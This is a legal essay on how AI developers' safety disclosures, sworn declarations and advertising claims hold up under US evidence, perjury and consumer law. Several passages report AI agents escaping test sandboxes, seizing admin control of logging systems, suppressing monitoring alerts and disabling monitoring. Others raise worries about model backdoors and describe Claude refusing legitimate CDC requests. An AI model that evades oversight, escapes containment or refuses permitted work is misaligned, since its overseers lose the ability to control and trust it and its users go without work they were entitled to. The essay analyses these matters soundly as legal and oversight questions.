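Suppose a system card contains two sentences: "The model left its sandbox in 3 of 200 runs" and "Our monitoring caught every attempt to misuse customer data." A plaintiff can offer the first against the developer to prove that the model escaped. The developer can't use the same rule to prove that its monitoring works. The rule covers only statements offered against the party that made them, which keeps companies from creating evidence for themselves by publishing it.

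The developer can insist on some context. Under federal Rule 106, if one side introduces part of a document, the other can require the introduction of any other part that in fairness should be considered with it, even if that part would otherwise be excluded as hearsay. California has a similar rule. If the next sentence in the card explained that all three escapes happened in a test with the locks deliberately removed, a court would probably let the developer introduce that sentence. A reassuring result from an unrelated test 200 pages later would be harder to introduce under these rules.

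The developer might also rely on the exception for business records. Rule 803(6) admits a record made at or near the time of the event it describes, by or from someone with knowledge, if making such records is a regular practice of a regular business activity. The other side can still keep the record out by showing that its source or method of preparation was untrustworthy. Test results that staff enter every day have a good chance of qualifying. A system card is less likely to qualify because its writers select from those results, often weeks later, for an audience that includes customers.

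Logs that a computer produces automatically may not be hearsay, because the federal definition of a statement covers only what a person asserts. The developer would instead have to show that the logging system produces accurate results. That could be seriously disputed if agents had taken administrator control of the systems that kept the logs.

Otherwise, the developer can call the people who did the work. Their testimony about monitoring is not hearsay, and the other side can cross-examine them. The developer can therefore still prove that a safeguard worked, but the asymmetry means it must use records and witnesses that an opponent can test, which are better evidence than the card.

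Because the rule has no exception for honest disclosure, a candid card is riskier to publish than a vague one. A developer that reports three escapes gives its opponents much more evidence than one that reports "strong containment performance."

### Reports and repairs after an accident

Developers write some of their most detailed accounts after something has gone wrong, when they expect to be sued or investigated. The leading case on such accounts is *Palmer v. Hoffman*, a 1943 US Supreme Court decision. Two days after a train hit a car at a level crossing, the train's engineer gave a statement to a railroad official and a representative of the state's public utilities commission. The engineer died before the trial, and the railroad offered the statement as a business record. The Court refused to admit it because, even if the railroad took such statements regularly, their main use was "in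 litigating, not in railroading".

OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face attack would face the same objection if OpenAI offered it as evidence, for example to prove that its commercial guardrails would have recognised the incident. The company could answer that it needs incident reports to repair its sandboxes, just as a railroad needs them to prevent crashes, and that it would have written one even if nobody had threatened to sue. That argument is stronger for notes engineers made while shutting agents out in early July than for a report written for publication.

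*Palmer* does not protect OpenAI when California offers the report as evidence. The concession that OpenAI's reasoning monitors "did not run" on the tests is the company's own statement, so the state can use it without showing that the report was prepared in the ordinary course of business.

Companies get more protection for repairs. If a company takes measures after an injury that would have made the injury less likely, Rule 407 bars using them as evidence of negligence, other culpable conduct, a defect or the need for a warning. California has a similar rule for negligence and culpable conduct. The point is to avoid discouraging repairs. If OpenAI switched on its reasoning monitors for all tests in August, the state could not argue from this alone that leaving them off in July was negligent.

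The protection is limited, because a court may admit the repair for another purpose, for example if the company disputes that the precaution was feasible. If OpenAI claimed that nobody could have monitored reasoning in its test environments, California could show that the company started doing so a few weeks later. Many courts also distinguish the repair from the investigation that led to it, and admit the investigation's findings. If a developer describes the fault and the fix in the same paragraph, only the description of the fix may therefore be protected.

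### What would OpenAI's 80 incidents prove?

California's complaint contains only what the state intends to prove, so it is not evidence of OpenAI's alleged admission. The state will need the original statement or a witness who heard it.

Whether the number is admissible depends first on who gave it. Smalley attributes it to "OpenAI officials", which could mean several kinds of people.

- A lawyer or compliance officer replying in writing to the state's subpoena would almost certainly have had authority to speak for OpenAI on that subject, and section 1222 would apply. The document would also fix the exact wording.
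- A senior executive speaking at a meeting would probably qualify because of the position. The state would then need testimony from someone in the room, who might well be one of its own lawyers.
- An engineer who volunteered the number in an interview would qualify easily in federal court if counting incidents was part of the job. In California, the state would have to show that OpenAI had authorised the engineer to speak for it.

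Whether a company's statement can be used in court also depends on the setting in which it was made. Law360's *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks* describes the subpoena as investigative, and an answer to investigators is generally usable in court. But if OpenAI gave the number during settlement talks, it could object under California's counterpart of federal Rule 408, which bars the use of statements made in such talks to prove liability. An exception to the hearsay rule removes only the hearsay objection, so privilege and other rules can still keep a statement out, according to materials from the CCCBA (2024), a county bar association in California.

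If the court admitted the figure, it would be good evidence of the minimum number of incidents, but not of how serious they were. The court couldn't calculate a rate from it, because nobody has published the number of tests. Eighty losses of control would be a rate of 0.8% in 10,000 tests, but 0.008% in a million. Even a low rate would be a poor defence to the claim that OpenAI endangered the public, because a single escape can harm an outside company. But the rate could still affect whether a particular assurance was misleading.

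The dates when OpenAI learned of the incidents would matter more than the total. If its staff had recorded 60 of the 80 incidents by the end of June, any assurance of strict control that the company gave in July would look very bad. If a review in September found all 80 in old logs, the July assurance would still have been wrong, but the people who gave it might not have known.

The number does not bind OpenAI, because the company gave it outside the lawsuit. OpenAI could testify that 70 of the 80 were agents opening a web page they should not have opened. To prove this, it would have to produce logs or witnesses, not just a blog post, and so disclose some of the detail that the state accuses it of withholding. OpenAI's reply to the suit, as quoted in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), mentions no count, but this adds little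 because companies rarely argue the details of a lawsuit through the press.

Some of the state's other evidence is easier to admit. Boone reports that Bonta also cites OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, and a research report a month later that found more capable models are harder to supervise. OpenAI published both, so there should be little dispute about who spoke or what was said.

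### Can leaders' warnings be used against their companies?

Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued five AI developers on 12 November, asking a judge to stop them from developing or deploying new AI models, according to the Associated Press' *Advocacy groups sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX* (2026). They rely on California's Unfair Competition Law. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the five practices the nonprofits call unlawful: letting AI systems improve themselves, developing AI that matches or exceeds humans, and deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks, hack outside computers or can escape control. The nonprofits also argue that this conduct is a public nuisance. Meta declined to comment, and the other companies did not immediately respond. No court had ruled by 13 November.

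The Irreplaceable Education Fund's complaint opens largely with warnings from the companies' own leaders. Some of these allegations would hold up much better than others under the rules of evidence.

Sam Altman's remarks are the most quotable but among the weakest as evidence. In 2015 he said that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world", and in February of that year he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. OpenAI was founded in December 2015, so Altman could not have been speaking for it in February. Section 1220 does not apply because he is not a defendant himself, so the nonprofits would have to show that OpenAI later adopted his views. Elon Musk compared AI to "summoning the demon" in 2014, before any SpaceX AI company existed, so his remark has the same problem.

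Dario Amodei was already running Anthropic in 2025 when he put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about 25%. He probably had authority to speak for the company about AI risk, and a court would not exclude the forecast just because it is an opinion. But the nonprofits cite a news article for it, and the article is the reporter's own out-of-court statement about what Amodei said. To prove he said it, they would need a recording, a witness or Amodei's own testimony, all of which they could probably get.

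Anthropic's registration statement for selling shares has neither problem. In an amendment filed two days before the suit, the company warned that the harm from a catastrophic AI incident could be too great for the whole insurance industry to underwrite. The registration statement is a formal company document, but Anthropic could answer that such filings are supposed to describe bad possibilities and that its lawyers had good reason to describe them broadly. The nonprofits also quote a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity", and Mark Zuckerberg's much milder remark that superhuman AI raises "many important concerns". Each statement can be used only against the company it came from, so Meta could object if the nonprofits tried to use Amodei's 25% figure to prove Meta's liability.

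Even if the judge admits every warning, the companies have good arguments that the warnings deserve little weight. Most of them concern future AI in general, not Claude, Gemini or ChatGPT as they exist now. The 25% probability is one person's judgment, and Anthropic could add that it covers what every developer might do, so an order stopping Anthropic alone might barely reduce it. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that some chief executives have also supported slowing development until safety measures catch up. The companies could present their warnings as part of that public debate and argue that punishing them for it would discourage other executives from speaking openly.

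Whether or not the forecasts are accurate, the nonprofits can still offer the warnings to show that the companies knew about the danger and carried on. Amodei's statement is very good evidence for that purpose, since he is the best source on what he believed. But to prove that the companies created an unlawful risk, and not only that they knew of a risk, the nonprofits need evidence about actual systems. Their examples of agents breaking into outside computers are more useful here than any of the quotations, if the nonprofits can prove the break-ins with something better than press reports.

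A judge will probably weigh all this without a jury, because California's Supreme Court held in *Nationwide Biweekly Administration v. Superior Court* (2020) that parties have no right to one in suits under the Unfair Competition Law. Judges are less likely than jurors to be swayed by a remark about the end of the world, and more likely to ask what it was based on. That question is also awkward for the companies, because if Anthropic tells the court that its chief executive's 25% estimate was a loose guess, legislators and customers can quote that answer the next time he gives a number.

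## Do sworn statements about training and safeguards deserve more trust?

An employee who swears to a safety claim risks prison if they know it is false, and may be questioned by someone trying to disprove it. These risks discourage lying, but they don't help when a witness is sincerely mistaken, and they do little about statements that are true but irrelevant. In Anthropic's 2026 dispute with the US military, the government ended up not contesting a sworn statement about Claude, yet Anthropic won in one court and lost in another.

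### What an oath adds

The general US perjury law (18 U.S.C. § 1621) makes it a crime to swear to tell the truth and then wilfully state something material that one does not believe. A statement is material if it could influence the decision at hand. The law applies to sworn testimony before Congress as well as in court, so it covered Sam Altman's 2023 Senate testimony.

Section 1623 applies only to proceedings in or connected with a court or grand jury, but it makes prosecution easier. Prosecutors using it do not need two witnesses to the falsehood, or one witness and independent corroboration, as section 1621 traditionally requires. If a witness swears to two things that cannot both be true, they also do not need to prove which one was false. Violating either section normally carries up to five years in prison.

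Much of the sworn evidence about AI systems is written. Section 1746 of title 28 of the U.S. Code lets a person sign and date a statement "under penalty of perjury" instead of swearing it before a notary. A lie in such a statement carries the same penalties as a lie on the witness stand.

People also risk prison for some unsworn lies. Section 1001 of title 18 makes it a crime to knowingly and wilfully make a materially false statement in a matter within the federal government's jurisdiction, again with a usual maximum of five years. An engineer who emailed invented test results to the government's testers at CAISI could be prosecuted under it. The section also covers concealing a material fact by a "trick, scheme, or device", although prosecutors generally have to show the speaker had a duty to disclose it.

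Section 1001 doesn't cover a blog post for the general public. It also doesn't cover an answer to a state official such as California's attorney general, which is a matter of state law. It exempts what parties and their lawyers tell a judge in a court case. A lawyer who misleads a judge can face professional discipline, but a claim in a company's brief doesn't carry the same criminal risk as the same claim in an executive's declaration.

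For statements to federal agencies, then, an oath adds less than one might expect. Prosecutors also seldom bring perjury charges over false statements in civil lawsuits. Two rules that usually accompany an oath in court probably do more than the oath to make testimony reliable.

The Federal Rules of Evidence require personal knowledge, so an ordinary witness may testify only about what they know first-hand. The rules of civil procedure apply the same requirement to declarations that a party uses to win a case without a trial. This matters in a large company, where bad news often doesn't reach executives. Suppose that engineers always notice when a safeguard fails, but the news has a 30% chance of being lost each time someone passes it up a level. An executive two levels above the engineers would hear of only 49% of failures. In the other 51%, the executive could sincerely swear that the safeguard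 worked. If working and failing safeguards were equally common, and executives always vouched for the working ones, an honest executive's declaration would raise belief in the safeguard from 50% to only 66%, while an honest engineer's would raise it to 100%.

An important exception applies when a party questions a company under oath before trial. The company can choose someone to speak for it, and that person must testify about whatever information is reasonably available to the company. The witness may have learned everything from colleagues and lawyers the week before, so the testimony is useful for finding out the company's position but is much weaker evidence of what happened in a test.

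The other rule is cross-examination, which often doesn't happen with written declarations. A judge may decide a case on declarations alone, and the signer faces questions only if the other side arranges a deposition (sworn questioning before trial) or the judge holds a hearing with witnesses.

### True answers that mislead

The leading case on misleading testimony is *Bronston v. United States* (1973). Samuel Bronston, a film producer, was testifying under oath about his company's bankruptcy when a creditor's lawyer asked whether he had any Swiss bank accounts. He truthfully said no. The lawyer then asked whether he had ever had one. Bronston replied that the company had had an account in Zurich for about six months. This was also true, but it implied that he had never had a personal Swiss account, when he had kept one in Geneva for about five years.

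A jury convicted Bronston of perjury, but the Supreme Court unanimously reversed. The Court reasoned that perjury requires a false statement, and that a lawyer who gets an evasive answer should ask again. In *Thompson v. United States* (2025), the Court similarly held that a federal law against making false statements to influence banks and bank regulators does not cover statements that are misleading but true.

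The same evasion would be easy in a case about AI. If a lawyer asked whether a model had ever escaped its test environment, a witness could answer, "We ran 400 containment tests on the release version, and it stayed inside every time." That could be true even if an earlier version had escaped twice. A careful lawyer would notice that the answer covered only one version and one set of tests, and would ask about the others. The company's own lawyers usually draft the text of a declaration, so there is no question to compare the answer with, and often nobody to ask a follow-up.

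Honest mistakes are not perjury either, since perjury requires that the witness did not believe the statement. As with the honest developer whose tests miss many failures, heavier penalties can't make such a witness more accurate. They may make a sensible witness more careful, but they may also make the testimony vaguer. Phrases such as "to my knowledge" and "I am not aware of" reduce the risk of perjury by turning a claim about the system into a claim about what the witness knows. A witness who had never looked for an escape could truthfully say "I am not aware of any escape."

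Forecasts are hard to punish for a related reason. A witness who swears that a model is "very unlikely" to cause serious harm has stated an opinion, and to prove perjury, a prosecutor would have to show that the witness did not believe it.

### What Anthropic swore about Claude

Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War, the government's current name for the Department of Defense, began over a contract. The department had been using Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security users, since March 2025. Anthropic's terms barred lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In February 2026, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, demanded terms that allowed every lawful use, and Anthropic refused. Hegseth then used two statutes to designate the company a supply chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a supplier from sensitive systems. On 9 March, Anthropic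 challenged the designations in two courts.

Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating the contract, set out the department's reasons in a four-page memo. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation, and that the model might contain "hidden biases or backdoors".

Thiyagu Ramasamy, who heads Anthropic's public sector business, answered in a declaration that once the military has deployed a Claude model, Anthropic cannot "access, alter, or shut down" it or see what the military asks it. The deployed model does not change by itself. Anthropic also can't patch it like ordinary software, but has to train a new model and replace the old one. Before a new model goes into use, the department and outside cloud companies test it without Anthropic's supervision.

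Judge Rita Lin ruled on the first challenge on 27 August, without a trial. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) described this evidence as "unrebutted" and found that Anthropic "undisputedly lacks" access to its deployed models. "Undisputedly" here means that the government had not produced evidence to the contrary, which is a weaker finding than one a judge reaches after hearing witnesses on both sides.

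The declaration is still strong evidence, mainly because the department did not dispute it. The department and its contractors control the systems that Claude Gov runs on, so they were well placed to look for a remote connection. They also had a strong reason to report one, since it would have gone a long way towards proving Michael's main allegation. An unanswered declaration is much weaker evidence when the opponent cannot check it. If Ramasamy had sworn that Anthropic never trained Claude to resist military instructions, the government might have left the claim unanswered simply because it cannot see Anthropic's training records.

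The ruling also did not depend on Ramasamy's declaration, which Lin's order called "not necessary to the Court's conclusion". Judges reviewing a government agency's decision normally consider only the material the agency had when it decided, and the declaration came later. Lin admitted it as background on the technology, not as proof that the department had decided wrongly. The department objected that Anthropic should have given the department the information instead of filing it in court. Lin replied that Anthropic had not known the department's reasons until after it sued. The department's lawyers had themselves relied on the declaration for its description of how the military tests new models.

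Ramasamy's declaration shows that a sweeping sworn statement can need qualifying. He said that, apart from the contract negotiations, Anthropic had "only ever received positive feedback" from government customers on Claude's performance. But in 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and Anthropic had to work with its partners to fix this. Ramasamy described the fix in the same declaration, so he wasn't hiding the problem, and Lin found no sign that the CDC was unhappy with how Anthropic resolved it. Still, a reader who saw only the sentence about positive feedback would not have expected that Claude had refused requests from a public health agency.

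### How the government's sworn statements fared

Michael also gave declarations, which show how sworn evidence can weaken under pressure. On 17 March he stated that Anthropic's leaders were reasonably likely to "alter or even shut off" the military's use of Claude before or during an operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he dropped that claim and discussed only the risk from model updates. By the summer, the government's lawyers told the court that real-time access to deployed models "is not DoW's true concern". Lin counted these shifting justifications among several signs that the official reasons were a pretext.

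None of this amounts to perjury. Michael made a prediction in his first declaration and dropped it in the second without contradicting it. He may have learned in between that he had misunderstood the technology. But someone who read only the first declaration would have seen a senior official's sworn warning about a danger that the government soon stopped alleging.

Some of Michael's evidence also seems to have been second-hand. In his memo, he complained that Anthropic's leaders had questioned the use of Claude in an active operation. In his declaration, he explained that an unnamed Anthropic executive had made a comment to a software supplier. Lin noted in the order that the record did not show whether the executive doubted that Claude could do the task, objected on moral or legal grounds, or had some other concern. Nobody disputed that Anthropic's Dario Amodei had told the department before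 the designation that the company did not object to that use.

Michael also swore that the department had considered less drastic measures than excluding Anthropic, as the law required. Lin found no document that discussed any such measure and gave his unsupported statement little weight. One of Michael's emails also counted against the government. On the morning of 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a security risk, Michael wrote to Amodei about the contract: "I think we are very close here." Lin found this hard to reconcile with Michael's description of Anthropic on 2 March as a hostile company that posed an unacceptable threat.

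Parties sometimes correct sworn evidence before anyone exposes an error. The docket in Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that on 12 May, a week before oral argument in the second case, the government filed a letter updating statements in its brief and in a declaration. Litigation leaves a dated public record of such changes, but companies' web pages often do not.

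### Why the second court ruled the other way

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, ruled two to one for the government in the second challenge, *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*, No. 26-1049. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, joined by Judge Neomi Rao.

Anthropic again argued, in its opening brief in April, that it had no way into deployed models (Miller and Swift, 2026, *No 'kill switch' to block US military's use of Claude*). The majority did not find that Anthropic had a secret way in. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which quotes the opinion at length, Katsas answered that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour through training in each new version, and that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber".

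The military will want newer models, and Anthropic decides how to train them. If Anthropic trained next year's Claude to refuse help with a certain kind of targeting, the model would refuse on the battlefield without anyone at the company intervening. Something similar but harmless happened to the CDC, whose requests failed because of how Anthropic had set up the commercial version. Nothing in the record suggests that anyone meant to obstruct the agency.

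Lin had also considered the government's argument that Anthropic might "poison" a future version. She answered that many technology suppliers could slip unwanted functions into an update, that the department tests each new Claude model before using it, and that nothing suggested Anthropic would commit covert sabotage. The two courts reached different results largely because the statutes required them to decide different questions.

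| | California district court | D.C. Circuit majority |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can create the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add functions or otherwise subvert it | Also "manipulate" it, even with good intentions |
| Question that decided the case | Is there reason to think Anthropic would secretly sabotage Claude? | Does Anthropic control what Claude will and won't do? |
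| Importance of Anthropic's lack of access | It removed the danger that the department first stressed | It mattered little, because training shapes the next version |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld |

On the majority's reading, the company's honesty was irrelevant. Katsas accepted that Anthropic acted with "noble intentions", but wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". He also had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower statute.

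The judges did disagree about one matter of fact, the government's motive, but more sworn evidence about Claude would not have helped either of them decide it. Lin concluded that officials had punished Anthropic for criticising them in public. Katsas concluded that they had acted because it refused a contract term. In the passage reproduced in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), he relies on the order of events. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years, yet the department gave it a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025. The department kept negotiating after Amodei published a long essay on the subject in January 2026, and acted only after the final refusal on 26 February. Lin looked at much the same dates but stressed that the refusal was public and that officials attacked the company's "rhetoric" the next day.

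Judge Karen Henderson dissented. At the oral argument in May, she had said she could see no "evidence of maliciousness" by the company, as Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported. She concluded in her opinion that "manipulate" covers only deliberately subversive and deceptive acts, because the statute uses it alongside words such as "sabotage". She wrote that the law was not meant for "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. On her reading, evidence about a company's motives and openness would matter.

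On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its reading when Congress's record points to a different kind of threat. The request was still pending in late November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

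Whatever the full court does, Anthropic could not easily have filled the gap with a better declaration. An executive can swear to how the company trained the current model, but for the next one can only make a promise or state a present intention, which the company may change. The department's best protection against an unwelcome change is to test each new version before using it, but those tests could miss a behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances.

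### Murati's testimony about the safety board

Sworn questioning can also reveal events inside a developer that it never described in public. In the spring of 2026, a federal jury in Oakland heard Elon Musk's claims that OpenAI and Altman had betrayed the organisation's charitable mission. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified in a recorded deposition that Altman had told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the deployment safety board, an internal group that reviewed models before release. She checked with Jason Kwon, a senior executive and lawyer at the company, whose account did not match Altman's. Murati said that Altman's statement was not true.

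OpenAI's public statements had been less specific. When the board dismissed Altman in November 2023, it announced only that he had not been consistently candid with it. In March 2024, after Altman had returned, OpenAI published a summary of a law firm's review, which attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about product safety. Both statements may be accurate, but nobody could have learned from them that two of the company's most senior people had received different accounts of whether a model needed a safety review.

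Altman told the jury that he was trustworthy. That is a general claim about his character, and it leaves room for an innocent explanation of this episode, such as a misunderstanding with the lawyers. Murati's testimony can't rule that out, because she knew at first hand what Altman and Kwon told her, but not what the lawyers had told Altman. Emails or messages between Altman and the legal team from that week would be better evidence of that than anything she could say.

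Other witnesses supported Murati's more general complaint. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, who had voted to dismiss Altman, said they had lost trust in him, as did Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who had written a long memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying. But Sutskever's deposition in October 2025 revealed that much of the memo's material had come from Murati, and that he had not checked some of it with the people it concerned. He said the experience had taught him the importance of first-hand knowledge. Without that questioning, an outsider could have treated the memo and Murati's testimony as independent sources and unknowingly counted some of the same evidence twice.

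Several people in the case also had their own interests. Murati and Musk each now run a competing AI company. But Murati had supported Altman's return in 2023, which makes it harder to dismiss her as a long-standing enemy.

In May the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted that finding. The verdict is therefore not evidence either way on whether Altman misled Murati. Her sworn account is still specific and partly checkable evidence, but no court has accepted or rejected it.

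### Four questions for any sworn statement

Suppose an AI company's vice-president signs this declaration: "Our monitoring systems were active during cybersecurity evaluations, and I am not aware of any model having left its test environment."

*Who knows this first-hand?* A vice-president probably doesn't read alert logs. If the statement rests on a briefing, whoever gave the briefing should sign a declaration, and so should whoever briefed them, back to someone who saw the logs. Michael's evidence about the unnamed executive would have been more useful coming from the supplier who heard the comment.

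The declaration gives no dates and names no model. "During cybersecurity evaluations" might mean all of them or only the three that the vice-president remembers. Ramasamy was clear that he was describing models the military had already deployed, which made it easy to see that his declaration could not answer a question about future ones.

*What has the witness not sworn to?* "Active" may mean only that the software was running, not that it could detect what the models were doing or that anybody read its alerts. The second half covers only what the vice-president was aware of, so it could be true however many models escaped. As the *Bronston* case shows, the other side is legally responsible for noticing such gaps. It helps to write down the plainest version of the claim ("no model left its test environment") and ask why the witness did not swear to that instead.

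A sworn statement that goes unchallenged deserves more trust if the opponent had both the access to test it and a motive to do so. The Department of War could examine the systems on which Claude ran. A customer who sues an AI company may need a court order to get its logs, and until the customer has them, their failure to contradict a declaration is almost no evidence that it is true. An opponent who wants to settle, or who is arguing about something else, may also leave a doubtful statement unchallenged.

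A declaration that did well on all four might read: "I lead the monitoring team. I checked the alert logs for all 212 cybersecurity evaluations of version 5.1 between 1 June and 31 July. The monitor ran in 209 of them. I do not know why it was off in the other three. The logs are attached." The company's lawyers would probably try to remove the fourth sentence because opponents could use it against the company. But a witness who discloses the three failures and supplies the logs makes the other 209 evaluations much easier to check.

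## When is a misleading safety claim unlawful towards customers or investors?

A developer that makes a false safety claim in a blog post may have broken consumer law if the claim misled people who use its products, or securities law if it misled people who bought its shares, even though the claim was not made under oath. Consumer law can penalise a company for a claim that its staff believed, but investors who sue for fraud usually have to prove *scienter*, meaning that the company knew its claim was false or was reckless about whether it was true.

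### Deception and the duty to have evidence

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices deceptive business practices in the United States under section 5 of the FTC Act. Under its 1983 policy, a statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers acting reasonably and is *material*, meaning likely to affect what they buy or how they use it. The FTC doesn't have to show that the company meant to mislead anyone. It considers the overall impression a claim gives, so a true statement can be deceptive. Samuel Bronston's true but misleading answer about Swiss bank accounts was not perjury, but an advertisement that misled buyers in the same way could break section 5.

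The FTC also requires *substantiation*, meaning a company must have a reasonable basis for a factual claim about its product before making it. If it advertises that "tests prove" something, it must have those tests. Otherwise, the evidence it needs depends on factors such as the cost of testing, what experts would expect, and how much harm a false claim could do. A developer would need much better evidence to claim that its model will not help people make nerve agents than to claim that it writes good emails.

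A company that advertises "our models stay in their test environments" without having checked breaks the substantiation rule, even if the claim is true.

Section 5 of the FTC Act bans deceptive claims, but the FTC generally can't fine a company for its first one. It usually gets an order against repeating the claim, and can then seek more than $50,000 for each violation. Customers can't sue under section 5 themselves.

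In 2025 the FTC applied these rules to Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text. Workado claimed over 98% accuracy across text from all the main AI programs, according to the agency's notice in the Federal Register (2025). The FTC alleged that the tool was 53% accurate in independent testing on general-purpose text. It also alleged that Workado said it had built the tool using blog posts and Wikipedia entries, when the underlying model was trained only to classify academic writing. Customers could have discovered the errors by trying the tool on texts whose origin they knew, but they could not check how Workado had trained it.

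Workado settled, so no court ruled on the allegations. The FTC approved the final order on 28 August 2025, as Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues* reports. The order bars Workado from making accuracy claims without what the FTC calls "competent and reliable evidence". Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims* (2025) notes that the standard for such evidence is still developing, but will probably require information about how a company trained and tested its model. The Workado case suggests that the tests must resemble how customers will use the product. By the same reasoning, a developer that tested refusals only in English would have little basis for claiming that its safeguards work in every language.

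An earlier FTC case was about physical safety. Evolv sold schools AI-based scanners for finding weapons. In 2024 the FTC alleged that the company had falsely claimed its scanners would detect all weapons while ignoring harmless items. The FTC said that in 2022 a school's scanner had missed a seven-inch knife that was later used in a stabbing. Evolv settled without admitting wrongdoing and had to let some schools cancel their contracts.

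### State laws and the hospital software case

State laws are often tougher than section 5. Many let the attorney general seek penalties for a first offence, and many let customers sue. Under California's Unfair Competition Law, which the state is using against OpenAI, a plaintiff only needs to show that the public was likely to be deceived. Florida's law has a similar test, and Florida can collect up to $10,000 per violation if the company knew or should have known that its conduct was deceptive.

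A state may be able to act against a misleading claim even if no customer has complained. In December 2025, California's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted an administrative judge's finding that Tesla had misled buyers by calling its driver-assistance software "Autopilot". Tesla replied that no customer had come forward with a problem. That might matter to a jury deciding on compensation, but it is not a defense when the legal test is whether the name was likely to mislead.

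*Kasky v. Nike* (2002) makes it harder for developers to argue in California that a blog post about safety research is not advertising. Nike had issued press releases and written letters to newspapers defending the working conditions in its suppliers' factories. California's Supreme Court held, by four votes to three, that these statements could be commercial speech subject to the state's advertising laws, because Nike was making factual claims about its own operations to an audience that included its customers. A developer's account of how it monitors its tests fits that description fairly well, though a system card written for researchers fits it less clearly.

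In the European Union, consumer law also bans misleading commercial practices without requiring proof of intent, and authorities can demand evidence for a company's factual claims. But the main directive protects only consumers, so a hospital or a bank that buys an AI system has to rely on other laws.

In 2024 Texas used its consumer law in a case about claims that Pieces Technologies made to hospitals. The company sold software that drafts summaries of patients' records, and at least four major Texas hospitals used it, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. Pieces advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. (A hallucination is a false statement that an AI system presents as fact.) Texas called the figure "likely inaccurate". Pieces denied wrongdoing and told HIPAA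 Journal that it "believes strongly that it has accurately set forth its hallucination rate".

Texas law allows penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm Over False Claims* (2024). But the firm, Pieces, stressed that its settlement was not financial, Healthcare Dive reported. The company agreed that for five years it would either explain clearly what its accuracy figures mean or have an outside auditor substantiate them, according to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*.

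The explanation matters because "one in 100,000" is unclear until the company says what it is counting. Pieces had announced that its software had written more than 5.4 million summaries. If the rate counts summaries, at most about 54 would contain a severe error. But if it counts individual statements, and each summary has 50, the same rate allows a severe error in one summary out of 2,000, or about 2,700 in all. Such a low rate also takes a lot of evidence to support. To be 95% confident that severe errors occur less than once in 100,000 summaries, a company would have to check about 300,000 randomly chosen summaries and find no severe errors.

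### Florida's case against OpenAI

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 1 June 2026. Much of the suit concerns harm that ChatGPT allegedly caused, including suicides and shootings, but part of it rests on what OpenAI told the public. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI falsely presented ChatGPT as safe, adequately tested, able to carry out complex tasks and possessing human characteristics. It also alleges that OpenAI failed to warn users of the dangers.

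Some of the statements Florida attacks would be much harder to prove false than others. OpenAI's statement that safety is "core to our mission" is hard to test, and so is Altman's description of GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket", which most people would recognise as a boast. Florida answers such claims with a study that found errors in about 45% of chatbots' answers on world events, but the study covered several companies' products and did not test expert work.

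The statement most open to challenge is "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default", because "by default" suggests that protections are on before a parent does anything. Florida alleges that the free version has no age check, that children do not have to link their accounts to a parent's, and that even parents with linked accounts get alerts only in "limited situations". OpenAI could reply that "helps keep" means some protection, not complete safety. If the case gets that far, the court would have to decide how a reasonable parent would understand the statement.

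The allegation about testing has a different weakness. Florida says OpenAI gave GPT-4o one week of safety evaluation instead of the months it needed, and quotes the company's preparedness team admitting that the process was "squeezed". If true, this is serious evidence of carelessness. But to show deception, the state must also show that OpenAI gave customers a different impression, and its written allegations don't identify a particular sentence that promised adequate testing.

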